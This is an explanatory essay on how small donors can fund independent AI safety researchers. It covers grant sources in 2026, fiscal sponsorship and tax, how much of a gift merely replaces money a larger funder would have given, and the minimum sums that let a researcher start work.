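# Small donors and independent AI safety researchers: when a gift makes a difference, and why pooling gifts is hard

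## Who are independent AI safety researchers, and who pays them?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), tests for dangerous abilities or deception, and theoretical work on alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend). Most researchers in the field earn a salary from an AI company, a university, a government institute or a nonprofit. Independent researchers have no employer that pays for this work, and live on grants of a few thousand to about a hundred thousand dollars.

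Much of the grant money comes from large funders, meaning foundations, funds and very rich donors who can each pay a researcher's whole budget. Some comes from small donors, people who give between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year and have no staff to assess grants. Whether a small donor's gift changes what a researcher does depends a good deal on how these researchers live and how money gets to them.

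In practice, "independent" means self-employed. A 2021 guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, describes the work of one such researcher, who chose their own agenda, published results mostly on an online forum, and earned about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took about a day to write and a month to get a response. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a newcomer's two months of moving between subfields, with a week or two on one open problem in each. The newcomer found the freedom wonderful and the work hard. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, by a former grantee, lists some of the usual drawbacks of freelancing, such as paying for their own social insurance, taking time off to do accounts and taxes, and saving for "dry periods" between grants.

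People become independent researchers for different reasons. Many are changing career and need some months of work to show before anyone will hire them. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the field's best-known source of small grants, wrote in late 2024 that it usually received applications from more than two-thirds of each cohort at MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers. *Some advice on independent research* describes others whose agendas are not a priority at any existing institution, and who go independent if they can persuade a funder to support them. Some cannot move to San Francisco or London, where the leading laboratories cluster.

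Independence can also mean independence from the AI companies. LTFF pointed out that these companies pay for a large fraction of technical safety work, and that a researcher who hopes for a job at one of them may hesitate to criticise it. In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. That money pays for work outside the AI companies, but it does not resolve LTFF's concern, because it still comes from one of them.

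### How the money reaches a researcher

Independent researchers usually have to apply for funding. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants spend about 45 minutes filling in a form covering their recent work, milestones, budget and what the funding would change. Staff may then read a work sample, contact a reference or hold an interview. They decide in about two weeks, and grantees send weekly updates and a final report. For requests up to $20,000, BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* take 15 minutes to apply for and about five days to decide, and BlueDot pays them as a lump sum.

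On Manifund, an online platform where donors choose which projects to fund, an applicant publishes a proposal, sets a minimum sum and a deadline, and signs a grant agreement. The applicant receives the money only if donors together offer at least the minimum by the deadline.

The agreement is short and fairly strict. One version of Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, signed in March 2026 for a software library for interpretability research, limits spending to the named project and requires the recipient to return any money left over. Manifund may ask for a progress report every six months, and may withhold or reclaim money if the recipient stops work. The recipient does not become an employee and must pay any tax. The organisers of ACX Grants, a programme that the blogger Scott Alexander runs, wrote in *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) that they think a grant to an individual in the United States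 is ordinary taxable income. An American with a $30,000 grant should expect to have noticeably less than that to live on. Some other countries tax research grants more lightly.

Tax also gives US donors a reason to give through a charity rather than directly to a researcher. Gifts to individuals are not deductible, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, but gifts to qualified charities are. From 2026, even taxpayers who do not itemise their deductions may deduct up to $1,000 a year in cash gifts to certain qualified organisations ($2,000 for a couple filing jointly). For someone who pays tax at 22 percent, giving $1,000 to such a charity instead of directly to a researcher saves $220 in tax.

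This is why researchers use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives tax-deductible gifts on behalf of a person or project that is not itself a charity. The sponsor holds the money, signs the agreements, makes the payments and files the returns. It cannot simply pass gifts on to the researcher. Donors cannot deduct gifts they set aside for a specific person, according to the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, and the Bush Foundation, a US grantmaker, accepts a sponsorship agreement only if the sponsor keeps "complete discretion and control over the use of funds" (*Fiscal sponsorship information*). So the donor supports a project that the charity has adopted as its own, and the charity could in principle refuse to pass the money on.

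Sponsorship matters even more to donors who give from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Most such funds pay only established charities, so the researcher must first find a sponsor, or the donor can give through a platform that acts as one. Manifund advertises this service in *Why self fund your regranting*.

Fiscal sponsorship costs money, and some sponsors won't take someone working alone. According to Manifund's *Ways to give*, the platform keeps 5 percent of donations. Ashgro, a sponsor for AI safety projects, typically charges between 5 and 10 percent. Convergence Analysis charges about 7 percent, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, but it only takes projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, which rules out most people working alone. Some training programmes also provide a sponsor. The *AI Safety Research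 Accelerator*, a 2026 programme in Cambridge, England, offered sponsorship through Meridian, so participants didn't need a university or nonprofit behind them.

Charities also find grants to individuals awkward. When LTFF closed in August 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund took its place, LTFF's outgoing head listed such grants among those that had taken a disproportionate amount of its parent charity's time and exposed the charity to disproportionate legal risk.

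### Who funds the field in 2026

The table below lists the main funders as of 1 November 2026, from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). "General applications" means a researcher can apply at any time or in a regular round, without waiting for a call on a set theme. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications | Outside donations |
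|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | No | Yes, above $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | No | No |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to major donors) | $60M | $200M | No | Yes, above $100,000 |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | No | No |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund, UK and Sweden) | No figure | $100M | No | Yes, from qualifying donors |
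| Survival and Flourishing Fund (money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz) | $35M | $64M | Yes | No |
| Lightcone Commons (shared grant rounds for several funders) | $0 | $45M | Yes | Yes, from donors who may give $50,000 or more |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (multi-donor fund) | About $15M | $40M | No | No |
| Schmidt Sciences (science foundation) | $10M | $20M | No | No |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | $0 | $11M | Yes | No |
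| GTR AI Safety Fund (a German investor's fund) | No figure | About $10M | Yes | Yes, from co-funders |
| Manifund (open platform) | $6M | $8M | Yes | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to LTFF) | $1.2M, as LTFF | $4M | Yes | Yes |

Together these funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The true total is somewhat lower because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. Grantmakers also expect staff at AI companies to give a great deal more.

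Little of this money is easy for someone working alone to get. BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund all take applications from individuals, and together they expect to give about $33 million, which is about 3% of the amount from Coefficient Giving. Lightcone Commons also pays individuals, and adding its $45 million raises the figure to 8%. Even that overstates what individuals can get, because all five also fund new organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes general applications, but the 115 grants in its main 2026 round went to organisations.

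Grant sizes differ just as much. Coefficient Giving made 232 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging nearly $1.8 million each, which is enough for almost sixty grants of $30,000. It sometimes makes grants as small as $12,000. In late 2024, LTFF wrote that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. BlueDot has since filled part of that gap. In late November 2026, its *Grants* page showed running totals of 1,359 rapid grants, which average about $3,200, and 84 career transition grants, which average about $63,000. Some of this money comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, which made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. In September 2026, it also handed its own career transition programme over to BlueDot, with a further grant to support it.

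Demand for grants still far exceeds supply, at least in the one open round with published numbers. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications for a pot of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money covered 33, at an average of $30,303. Some of the other 58 endorsed projects may have found funding elsewhere, so 58 is the most that could have gone unfunded. *Find funding fast* quotes the organisers' initial view that smaller grants get "the least attention from existing funders".

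Small donors have even fewer options. Most funders that accept outside money want tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone with $1,000 can give to a project on Manifund or to the Transformative AI Fund, which is run by the charity programme EA Funds and open to "donors of all sizes". They can also find a researcher and pay that person directly.

### A researcher who needs $30,000 and a donor with $1,000

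A typical independent researcher might need $30,000 to work full-time for six months, and a typical small donor might have $1,000 to give. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes a $25,000 grant in July 2023 that funded six months of interpretability work by the independent researcher Joseph Bloom, and a $7,200 grant that October that funded five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Bloom went on to lead a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Long founded a research organisation. These cases are good evidence of what such sums can fund, but Manifund chose them as its best results for a fundraising appeal, so they don't reliably show how the typical grant turns out.

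The *counterfactual impact* of the donor's gift is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. If the researcher would do the same six months of work either way, the gift has no counterfactual impact on the research, however good the research is. The impact can also be partial. BlueDot does not require applicants to show that their plans are impossible without a grant, and counts an earlier start, full-time work or a more ambitious plan as a change worth paying for.

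*Displacement* is the part of a gift that only replaces money another funder would have given. Donors call it "funging", from "fungible". Say a large fund has decided to make sure the researcher gets $30,000. If the donor gives $1,000, the fund pays $29,000 instead of $30,000. The researcher's budget is the same, so displacement is the full $1,000, and the donor has in effect given the fund $1,000 to spend on something else. If the fund had cut its grant by only $400, displacement would be $400 and the researcher would have an extra $600.

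The *funding threshold* is the smallest total sum that changes what the researcher does. Here it is $30,000, if the researcher has a job and can't afford to leave it for less. If other people have offered $12,000, the donor's $1,000 gift raises the total to $13,000 and the researcher stays in the job. If the others had offered $29,000, the same gift would have let the work begin. EA Funds says that funding at this scale is often all-or-nothing, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs. EA Funds was raising money for such grants when it wrote this, but Manifund lets applicants name a minimum, which also suggests that some projects need a certain sum to start.

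*Room for more funding* is the amount a recipient could still put to good use. For a researcher who can use $30,000, it falls to $18,000 once others have offered $12,000. Donors often look at this number first, but it is a poor guide on its own, because they can't tell from it whether a large fund is about to supply the remaining money or whether the next $1,000 will change anything.

The donor's $1,000 can therefore fail to change the research in two ways. Someone else might have paid for the six months of work anyway. Or no one else will pay, and $1,000 is too little of the $30,000 for the researcher to start.

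## Would a larger funder have paid anyway?

### The giver's dilemma

Donors who search carefully for good projects often find the same ones, and each would be happy for someone else to pay. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* described the resulting problem in 2014. GiveWell recommends charities to the public, and at the time it also advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In GiveWell's example, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice finds out that Bob plans to pay, she does best to give nothing and use her money elsewhere, and the same goes for Bob. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to act.

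Suppose Alice and Bob run two funds that both want to fund the researcher who needs $30,000. Whoever pays first leaves the other with $30,000 for something else. If both wait too long, the researcher stays in their job and both funds lose a project they thought worth paying for. GiveWell prefers that they be honest with each other and pay $15,000 each. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the post, thought this was best only if each donor trusts their own judgement more than the other's. If they agree on the next-best project, it doesn't much matter who pays for which.

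In a real case that year, a donor told GiveWell privately that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise no more than $6.3 million, while the donor would have gone up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted on the donor's plans, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI from other people, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same as without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. They agreed on a target of $6.8 million, so in effect half of the gift added to SCI's total and half replaced other donors' money.

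### What a displaced gift is worth

Displacement doesn't destroy money. The large funder keeps what it would have paid and can spend it on another grant, so the value of a gift depends on both of the places where the money can end up:

value of the gift = d × [(1 − f) × v + f × w]

Here *d* is the size of the gift, and *f* is the fraction of it that only replaces the large funder's money. *v* is the value of each dollar given to the researcher, and *w* is the value of each dollar in the large funder's next-best grant, both in whatever units the donor cares about. The formula treats every dollar given to the researcher as equally useful. That is wrong for someone who can't start without the full $30,000, but it lets us look at displacement on its own.

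The table below shows the value of a $1,000 gift when each dollar at the researcher is worth 10 units.

| Fraction displaced (f) | Next-best grant worth 8 per dollar | Worth 2 per dollar | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

If a larger funder would have covered the donor's $1,000 anyway, the gift frees that money for the funder's next-best grant. If that grant is four-fifths as good, the gift loses only a fifth of its value. A single $1,000 gift doesn't pay for another $30,000 grant, but thirty would, so on average each one pays for a thirtieth of a grant.

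The loss from displacement is d × f × (v − w), so it depends on how far the donor and the large funder disagree. Suppose a donor gives to an interpretability researcher because they think little of AI policy work. If the large funder would have supported that researcher and now spends the spare money on policy, the donor has in effect paid for policy work, and the middle column applies. A donor who shares the large funder's priorities is closer to the left-hand column and loses less.

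### Have large funders already taken the good opportunities?

There is a simple argument that small gifts to AI safety achieve very little. Large funders have plenty of money and employ people to look for good grants. A researcher they already fund doesn't need the small donor, and if they haven't funded someone, they may have seen a fault that the small donor missed. That leaves good researchers whom the large funders haven't noticed yet, and a gift to one of them may only provide the money some months before a large funder would have.

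The usual reply is that a refusal is weak evidence about whether a project is good. A funder with limited money ranks its options and stops when the money runs out, and the project just below the cutoff is almost as good as the one just above it. The value of a small gift depends on how much good one more dollar does at that cutoff. This may be a lot even if the funder is very rich, because a funder that plans to give for decades will turn down good projects today to save for better ones. If a small gift replaces money the funder would have given, the funder's money goes to another project near the cutoff.

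This reply depends on the funder spending what it saves. A fund with a fixed annual budget will move on to the next project on its list. But some funders already have enough money for every project they consider good enough, and others have more money than their staff have time to allocate. These funders will leave a spare $1,000 unspent until they lower their standard, hire more staff or find new projects. The money still has value, but a donor who thinks safety research is most useful in the next few years should set *w* well below *v*.

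Small funds that take open applications have usually been short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund once published sketches of the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money, and expected new donations to pay for similar ones. Bergal (2023) reported that the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, when less money was available for the field. Under the new standard, it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, assuming its scores were consistent. Monthly applications grew from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. The fund was appealing for donations, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. But the grantmaking.ai round also ran out of money before funding most of the projects its reviewers had endorsed.

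Some of the funders that an independent researcher can apply to today are much shorter of money than others. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and, according to EA Funds, could spend several times more. If a small donor pays for work the fund would have supported, the money saved should reach another applicant quite soon. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, and Manifund counted $9.15 million in BlueDot grants up to 1 November. Some of the $71 million pays for courses, staff and a new campus, but BlueDot's grants probably depend more on finding good applicants than on having another $1,000.

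Coefficient Giving is harder to judge. In 2026 it raised its budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. EA Funds quotes it as saying this was mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other funders to give more in future. That supports the reply, because a large funder that expected more money did start spending faster. However, the increase was for global health, where GiveWell could already name places to spend the money. EA Funds thinks the shortage in AI safety is of organisations that can hire people and run projects. If that is right, money saved at the largest funders may go unspent for a while.

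Another objection is that the value of additional funding falls faster in research than in global health. Most of the cost of research is salaries, and once a funder has paid everyone it thinks is good, the next person could be much worse. This is plausible for a single research group with few strong candidates. It looks less likely across the field, at least for small grants, because the grantmaking.ai reviewers endorsed many applicants they could not fund.

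The pessimistic argument is therefore weakest for researchers who would otherwise turn to a small fund that is short of money, and stronger for those who would turn to a funder with money to spare.

### When the funder pays everything or nothing

GiveWell's charities could use almost any sum, so a large funder could reduce its grant to account for what other people gave. But if a researcher can't leave their job for less than $30,000, a large funder that likes the proposal will usually pay the full amount, and one that doesn't will pay nothing. So *f* tends to be close to 0 or 1, and the donor seldom knows which.

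In practice, a donor can treat *f* as the probability that a large funder would have paid. If that probability is 60%, the gift is worth 10 units per dollar when the funder would not have paid, and the next-best grant is worth 8, then the expected value of the $1,000 gift is 1,000 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8), or 8,800 units. The actual value is 8,000 units if the funder would have paid and 10,000 if not.

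A small gift can also have little effect even when it doesn't displace a larger funder's money. If the fund approves $30,000 without knowing about the donor's $1,000, the researcher gets $31,000. At $5,000 a month, the extra money buys about six more days of work, and those days may be worth less than the average day. The researcher may also ask for $1,000 less in the next application, in which case the gift displaces the fund's money later.

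Some funders are willing to pay less than the full amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that its offer may differ considerably from what they asked for. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and also awards grants through Manifund, once funded part of an AI safety project to leave room for other donors and limit his own conflict of interest. In cases like these, *f* can fall somewhere in the middle.

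The researchers who look best to small donors are also the ones most likely to get money elsewhere. In the grantmaking.ai round, 6% of all applicants received a grant, compared with 36% of those whom reviewers endorsed. A donor who picked an endorsed applicant at random before the results came out would have faced at least a 36% chance that a larger funder would pay anyway, since other funds might also have paid. The same problem arises with well-known researchers. EA Funds, arguing for giving to a fund instead, warns that people who give on their own tend to fund what is easiest to find, which is "disproportionately what least needs a marginal dollar".

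A larger funder is less likely to support good researchers whom grantmakers don't know. Manifund argues in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that networks, location and expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, so a researcher outside its staff's networks can't easily get its attention by applying.

### What a large funder can do about displacement

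A large funder can decide how small gifts will affect its grants. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared the main options. Good Ventures could wait for small donors to give in December, then fill the remaining funding gaps in February. It could match small donors dollar for dollar. Or it could commit to paying a fixed share of each gap whatever anyone else did, which GiveWell called "splitting".

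The table below applies these policies to the researcher who needs $30,000, when small donors together give either nothing or $6,000.

| Large funder's policy | Pays if small donors give $0 | Pays if they give $6,000 | Researcher's total with the $6,000 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then fill the gap | $30,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 | 1 |
| Pay a fixed half | $15,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 | 0 |
| Match dollar for dollar | $0 | $6,000 | $12,000 | −1 |

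Filling the gap is the only one of these policies that gets this researcher to $30,000, and the only one under which the small donors add nothing. GiveWell objected that filling the gap would give individuals a lasting reason to stop supporting the charities. It expected most not to notice unprompted, but it wanted to be open about what their gifts would do. In 2014 it had already rejected waiting, and had Good Ventures announce its grants before most individuals gave, so that a later gift would add to the charity's total unless the charity had reached its maximum.

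For 2015, GiveWell chose splitting, with an exception. It recommended that Good Ventures fully fund the most valuable gaps, which came to $24.9 million, because filling them mattered more than other donors' incentives. Good Ventures' total would be either that amount or half the cost of the wider set of good opportunities, whichever was larger. That year the half was larger, at about $44.4 million. GiveWell admitted that it chose 50% partly for appearances, because it didn't want to seem to be basing the figure on what it expected individuals to give.

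In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali said he had not come across splitting before, but thought it a defensible way to coordinate with donors whom GiveWell couldn't talk to individually. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, found it troubling. He thought the policy implied that donors should be guarded and give no more than their fair share, and asked what beliefs about the world could justify that when Good Ventures could have funded the charities in full. Good Ventures replaced the policy in 2016 with a budget that didn't depend on the size of the gaps. Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, still didn't want a reputation for closing every gap it saw, because it feared that other donors would avoid the causes it cared about.

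Hoffman's criticism applies more strongly to individual researchers than to large charities. A charity that gets half the money it still needs can do about half of the extra work, but a researcher who gets $15,000 of the $30,000 they need may not start at all. GiveWell itself said that other donors' incentives matter less where no other donor is a natural fit, and many independent researchers have no such donor. A large funder that likes one of these researchers therefore has good reason to pay the full amount.

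Some funders still match donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges to some applicants in its 2026 rounds, for instance $2 for each $1 from outside donors, up to a limit. It wants grantees to have more sources of money and depend on it less. Open Philanthropy once matched donations to the Long-Term Future Fund two to one, as a stopgap while the fund tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy.

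A two-to-one match makes *f* equal to −2, because the large funder pays $2,000 more when the donor gives $1,000. With *v* at 10 and *w* at 8, the gift is worth 1,000 × (3 × 10 − 2 × 8), or 14,000 units. The match raises the gift's value by 40% rather than tripling it, because the matching money would otherwise have gone to another good grant. If other donors would have used up the whole pledge anyway, the gift draws no extra money and is worth 10,000 units, the same as an unmatched gift.

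### Why fixed shares still displace gifts over several years

Within a single year, splitting avoids displacement because the large funder's payment doesn't change when a small donor gives. But if the gap carries over to the next year, the small donor's gift will have made it smaller, so the large funder will pay less when it covers half.

Suppose a research group has a funding gap of $100,000 and a large funder pays half of whatever remains each year. In the first year it pays $50,000, leaving $50,000. A small donor then gives $1,000, which reduces the gap to $49,000. The next year the large funder pays $24,500 instead of $25,000, saving $500. It saves another $250 the year after and $125 the year after that. Over those three years it pays $875 less than it would have without the gift, so the donor's $1,000 has added only $125 to the group's funding.

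Displacement is smaller if opportunities disappear when nobody pays for them. Let *x* be the share of the unfilled gap that is lost each year because people leave or the work stops being worth doing. Each dollar a donor gives has a chance *x* of meeting a need that would otherwise have been lost that year, in which case the whole dollar counts. If the need would have survived, the large funder would have paid for half of it, and the other half would have waited another year, when the same thing would happen again. Let *I* be the share of the gift that is not displaced in the long run. Then *I* = *x* + ½(1 − *x*) × *I*, which gives *I* = 2*x* / (1 + *x*).

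| Share of the gap lost each year (x) | Lasting effect of a $1,000 gift |
|---|---|
| 10% | $182 |
| 25% | $400 |
| 50% | $667 |
| 100% | $1,000 |

GiveWell knew in 2014 that a gift might lead Good Ventures to give less the following year. It called the link "very indirect and rough", because charities' situations change a lot from year to year and GiveWell tended to recommend round numbers. This is a fair point about any single gift, but rounding doesn't remove the effect on average, because thirty small gifts may leave the recommended amount unchanged and the next one may lower it by a lot.

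Independent researchers are usually nearer the bottom of the table than established charities. EA Funds notes that applicants who can't get money in time may take a secure job or start a PhD instead. If the researcher would do that, there is little left for a large funder to fund next year. A researcher who would keep working while living on savings and apply again is more like a charity with a lasting funding gap, and a gift now is more likely to replace a later grant.

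### How to estimate displacement before giving

Funders try to find out who else might pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which the fund has since replaced, asked which other funders an applicant was approaching and how likely each was to say yes. It also asked who had refused, whether any past supporters had withdrawn, and how much money was already available. Any large funder that asks these questions can reduce its grant when a small donor gives, or turn the applicant down because someone else seems likely to pay.

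Funders also share applications. Lightcone Commons imports them from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and LTFF, according to Manifund, so a researcher who posts a proposal on Manifund for small donors may also be considered for money from a much larger pool. In *Long Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, a manager of that fund said it sometimes forwarded applications to others with the applicant's permission, though not systematically. Lightcone Commons also gives some people a budget to pay projects immediately. To account for one kind of displacement, it refunds them from the first money the next round awards to the same project, but it does not refund outside donors who pay early.

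These practices show that displacement happens, but they don't give a typical value of *f* for independent researchers. A small donor has to estimate it case by case, and most of the fund's questions work just as well in an email:

- Which funders have you applied to, or do you plan to apply to? When will they decide, and how likely do you think each is to say yes?
- Who has turned you down for this work, and did they say why?
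- Has anyone who funded you before decided not to this time?
- How much money do you already have for the project?
- What will you do over the next six months if you don't raise the money?
- If I give $1,000, will you ask anyone else for $1,000 less?

A refusal lowers *f*, but a refusal for lack of money is a much better sign than one based on doubts that the plan would work. Such doubts should also lower the donor's estimate of *v*. A researcher who plans to do the same work with or without funding may not need the gift, even if no large funder is interested.

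Suppose the researcher has applied to two funds and puts the chances at 30% and 20%. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one pays would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. But both funds read the same proposal and tend to like the same people, so the true figure is probably between 30% and 44%. If the next-best grant is worth 8 per dollar, the gift is worth between 9,120 and 9,400 units, and if it is worth only 2, the range is 6,480 to 7,600. A rough guess at *f* is therefore enough for donors who largely agree with the likely funder, but donors who disagree with it should estimate *f* more carefully.

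The researcher's answers may not be fully reliable, because someone who needs money has a reason to play down their other prospects, just as Alice and Bob have a reason to hide their plans. Many applicants also don't know their chances. Dates are easier to check. BlueDot takes about two weeks, and the GTR fund aims to give a first response within 21 days. The Transformative AI Fund says six to eight weeks but warns of delays, and a Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months.

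If the fund's decision is two weeks away, the donor can usually wait for it, but if it is six months away, the researcher may well give up and take a job first. The donor could instead promise to give only if the fund refuses, which spares the researcher some uncertainty and avoids replacing money the fund would have given. But if the fund hears about a promise large enough to cover the whole budget, it has a reason to refuse.

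## How much money does it take to change what a researcher does?

Even when no larger funder will pay, a small gift may be too little to change what a researcher does. The amount needed depends on what six months of work costs and on what the researcher has to give up to do it.

### Why research time comes in lumps

A gift of $1,000 pays for six days of work, which is not enough for anyone to leave a job. An employee has to resign or negotiate unpaid leave, and a lease often runs for a year. With only three months of money, and some funders taking a month or more to answer, a researcher has to start applying for the next grant almost as soon as the work begins.

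The research itself also takes time to produce results. Bloom, the interpretability researcher, spent the first three months of his Manifund grant studying small models trained to move around a simple grid, and several of his methods failed. His best-known work came after he changed topic, by which time a two-month grant would have ended.

Large programmes therefore pay for months at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute expects most projects in its Alignment Project to last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. MATS takes people for 12 weeks, then offers extensions of 6 to 12 months. More than 80% of those who apply for an extension receive one.

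A good outside offer can raise the amount a researcher needs well above the cost of living. In Manifund's *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a team raising money for an interpretability project warned donors that two of its members were also applying to MATS and to jobs, and might leave early. The AI company Anthropic pays its research fellows $3,850 a week, or a little more than $65,000 over four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Someone with that offer would give up a lot of money by accepting $30,000 for six months of independent work.

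### What six months costs

Fellowship stipends are a useful guide to what researchers need to live on in 2026, though they are rising quickly. MATS offered $5,000 a month for autumn 2026, and its winter 2027 programme will pay $6,400 a month on top of housing, meals and travel. MATS pays $7,680 a month during extensions, which is probably the better comparison for someone who pays their own rent.

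Here are two sample budgets for six months in the United States. The lean one fits within $30,000, and the other starts from the MATS extension stipend.

| Item | Lean budget | Budget at the fellowship rate |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $17,400 | $31,600 |
| Tax | $5,100 | $11,500 |
| Health insurance | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Computing and access to AI models | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Desk space | $0 | $1,500 |
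| Fiscal sponsor's fee (5%) | $1,500 | $3,100 |
| **Total** | **$30,000** | **$62,700** |

Both budgets rest on rough assumptions of $500 a month for insurance and a tax rate, applied after work expenses, of 20% in the lean budget and 25% in the other. The researcher on the lean budget works from home and has $2,900 a month for rent, food and everything else, which is manageable in a cheap city and very tight in Berkeley. In a country with public health care and no tax on research grants, the same person could live equally well on a grant of about $21,500.

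Desk space is cheap if people share it. A donor on Manifund thought $5,000 was a bargain for two months of office space in Sydney. If ten people used it, each desk would cost $250 a month, the figure in the second budget.

Computing costs vary much more. In early 2024, Bloom was training sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into concepts a person can often recognise. Training one on a small model took about 12 hours at $3 an hour, and he wanted about a dozen, so one set cost roughly $400. The lean budget pays for about one set a month. Bloom warned that his earlier allowance of $10,000 a year might need to be two to five times larger.

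Computing allowances have since grown a great deal. MATS offered $12,000 for all 12 weeks of its summer 2026 programme, while for winter 2027 it offers up to $16,000 a month in technical subjects. Six months at that limit would cost $96,000, more than either entire sample budget.

A researcher who runs a service for other people has further costs. Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, and in early 2024 he asked for $250,000 to run it for a year. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he budgeted $90,000 for tax, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and $3,000 a month for contractors and other help. His own living costs were $5,000 to $7,000 a month, about a quarter to a third of the total.

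### Thresholds from a trip to a full year

Many useful things cost far less than six months of someone's time. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists grants made between April 2025 and June 2026 by regrantors, who award donors' money on their own judgement. The grants include $502 towards a trip from China to a conference on controlling AI systems, and $900 for a student to present interpretability work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. One regrantor gave $32,000 for a three-month career change. Another paid $10,000 in August 2025 and $10,000 in September for three months of full-time work on Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models.

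The table below combines these grants with the stipends and sample budgets.

| What the money makes possible | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| A conference trip | $500 to $2,000 |
| A month of computing | $400 for one set of small experiments, up to $16,000 at the MATS limit |
| A bridge of four to six weeks between grants | $5,000 to $12,000 |
| Three months of full-time work | $15,000 to $32,000 |
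| A six-month trial | $30,000 to $63,000 |
| A full year | $60,000 to $125,000 |

LTFF estimated in late 2024 that $1 million paid for roughly ten years of one person's work, which fits the range for a full year.

Acting alone, a donor with $1,000 can pay for many of the trips and sometimes for a set of experiments. A bridge grant would take at least five such donors, and a six-month trial at least thirty. The bridge grant may still be the better value if it keeps an experienced researcher from taking another job a few weeks before a larger grant arrives.

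By early December 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had also published a list of grants, with amounts, that it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. It fictionalised the cases to protect applicants and didn't reveal which ones it had funded. Six of the nine appear below.

| Borderline case | Sum | Length | Per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for screening DNA synthesis | $105,000 | 10 months | $10,500 |
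| Independent research on deception in language models | $60,000 | 6 months | $10,000 |
| A test of goal-directed behaviour in language models, by three people | $65,000 | 3 months each | $7,200 |
| Finishing a book on AI governance | $25,000 | 4 months | $6,250 |
| A study of coalitions in AI governance | $40,000 | 8 months | $5,000 |
| Replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs | $6,000 | Weekends only | – |

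The cheapest full-time case matches the lean budget of $5,000 a month. The case closest to a typical independent researcher's request, six months of work on deception, cost twice as much. A handful of small donors could have raised only the $6,000, and that applicant already had a full-time job in industry.

These decisions date from 2024, but the LTFF's successor makes grants of a similar size, typically $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

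### Spending with no threshold

For some costs, any extra money helps. At Bloom's 2024 prices, each additional $36 paid to train another sparse autoencoder, so $1,000 was enough for 27. Fees for commercial AI models and hourly payments to contractors or experiment participants work in much the same way. A researcher already working full-time on savings can also use any sum to keep going a little longer.

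BlueDot has run a small grants scheme of this kind for people on its technical project course. Applicants need an idea, some first experiments and a rough cost estimate, and the grants don't cover personal expenses. This suits people whose research time is already funded or who work on their research in the evenings. It does little for someone who can't afford to leave a job, because extra computing doesn't help without time to run experiments.

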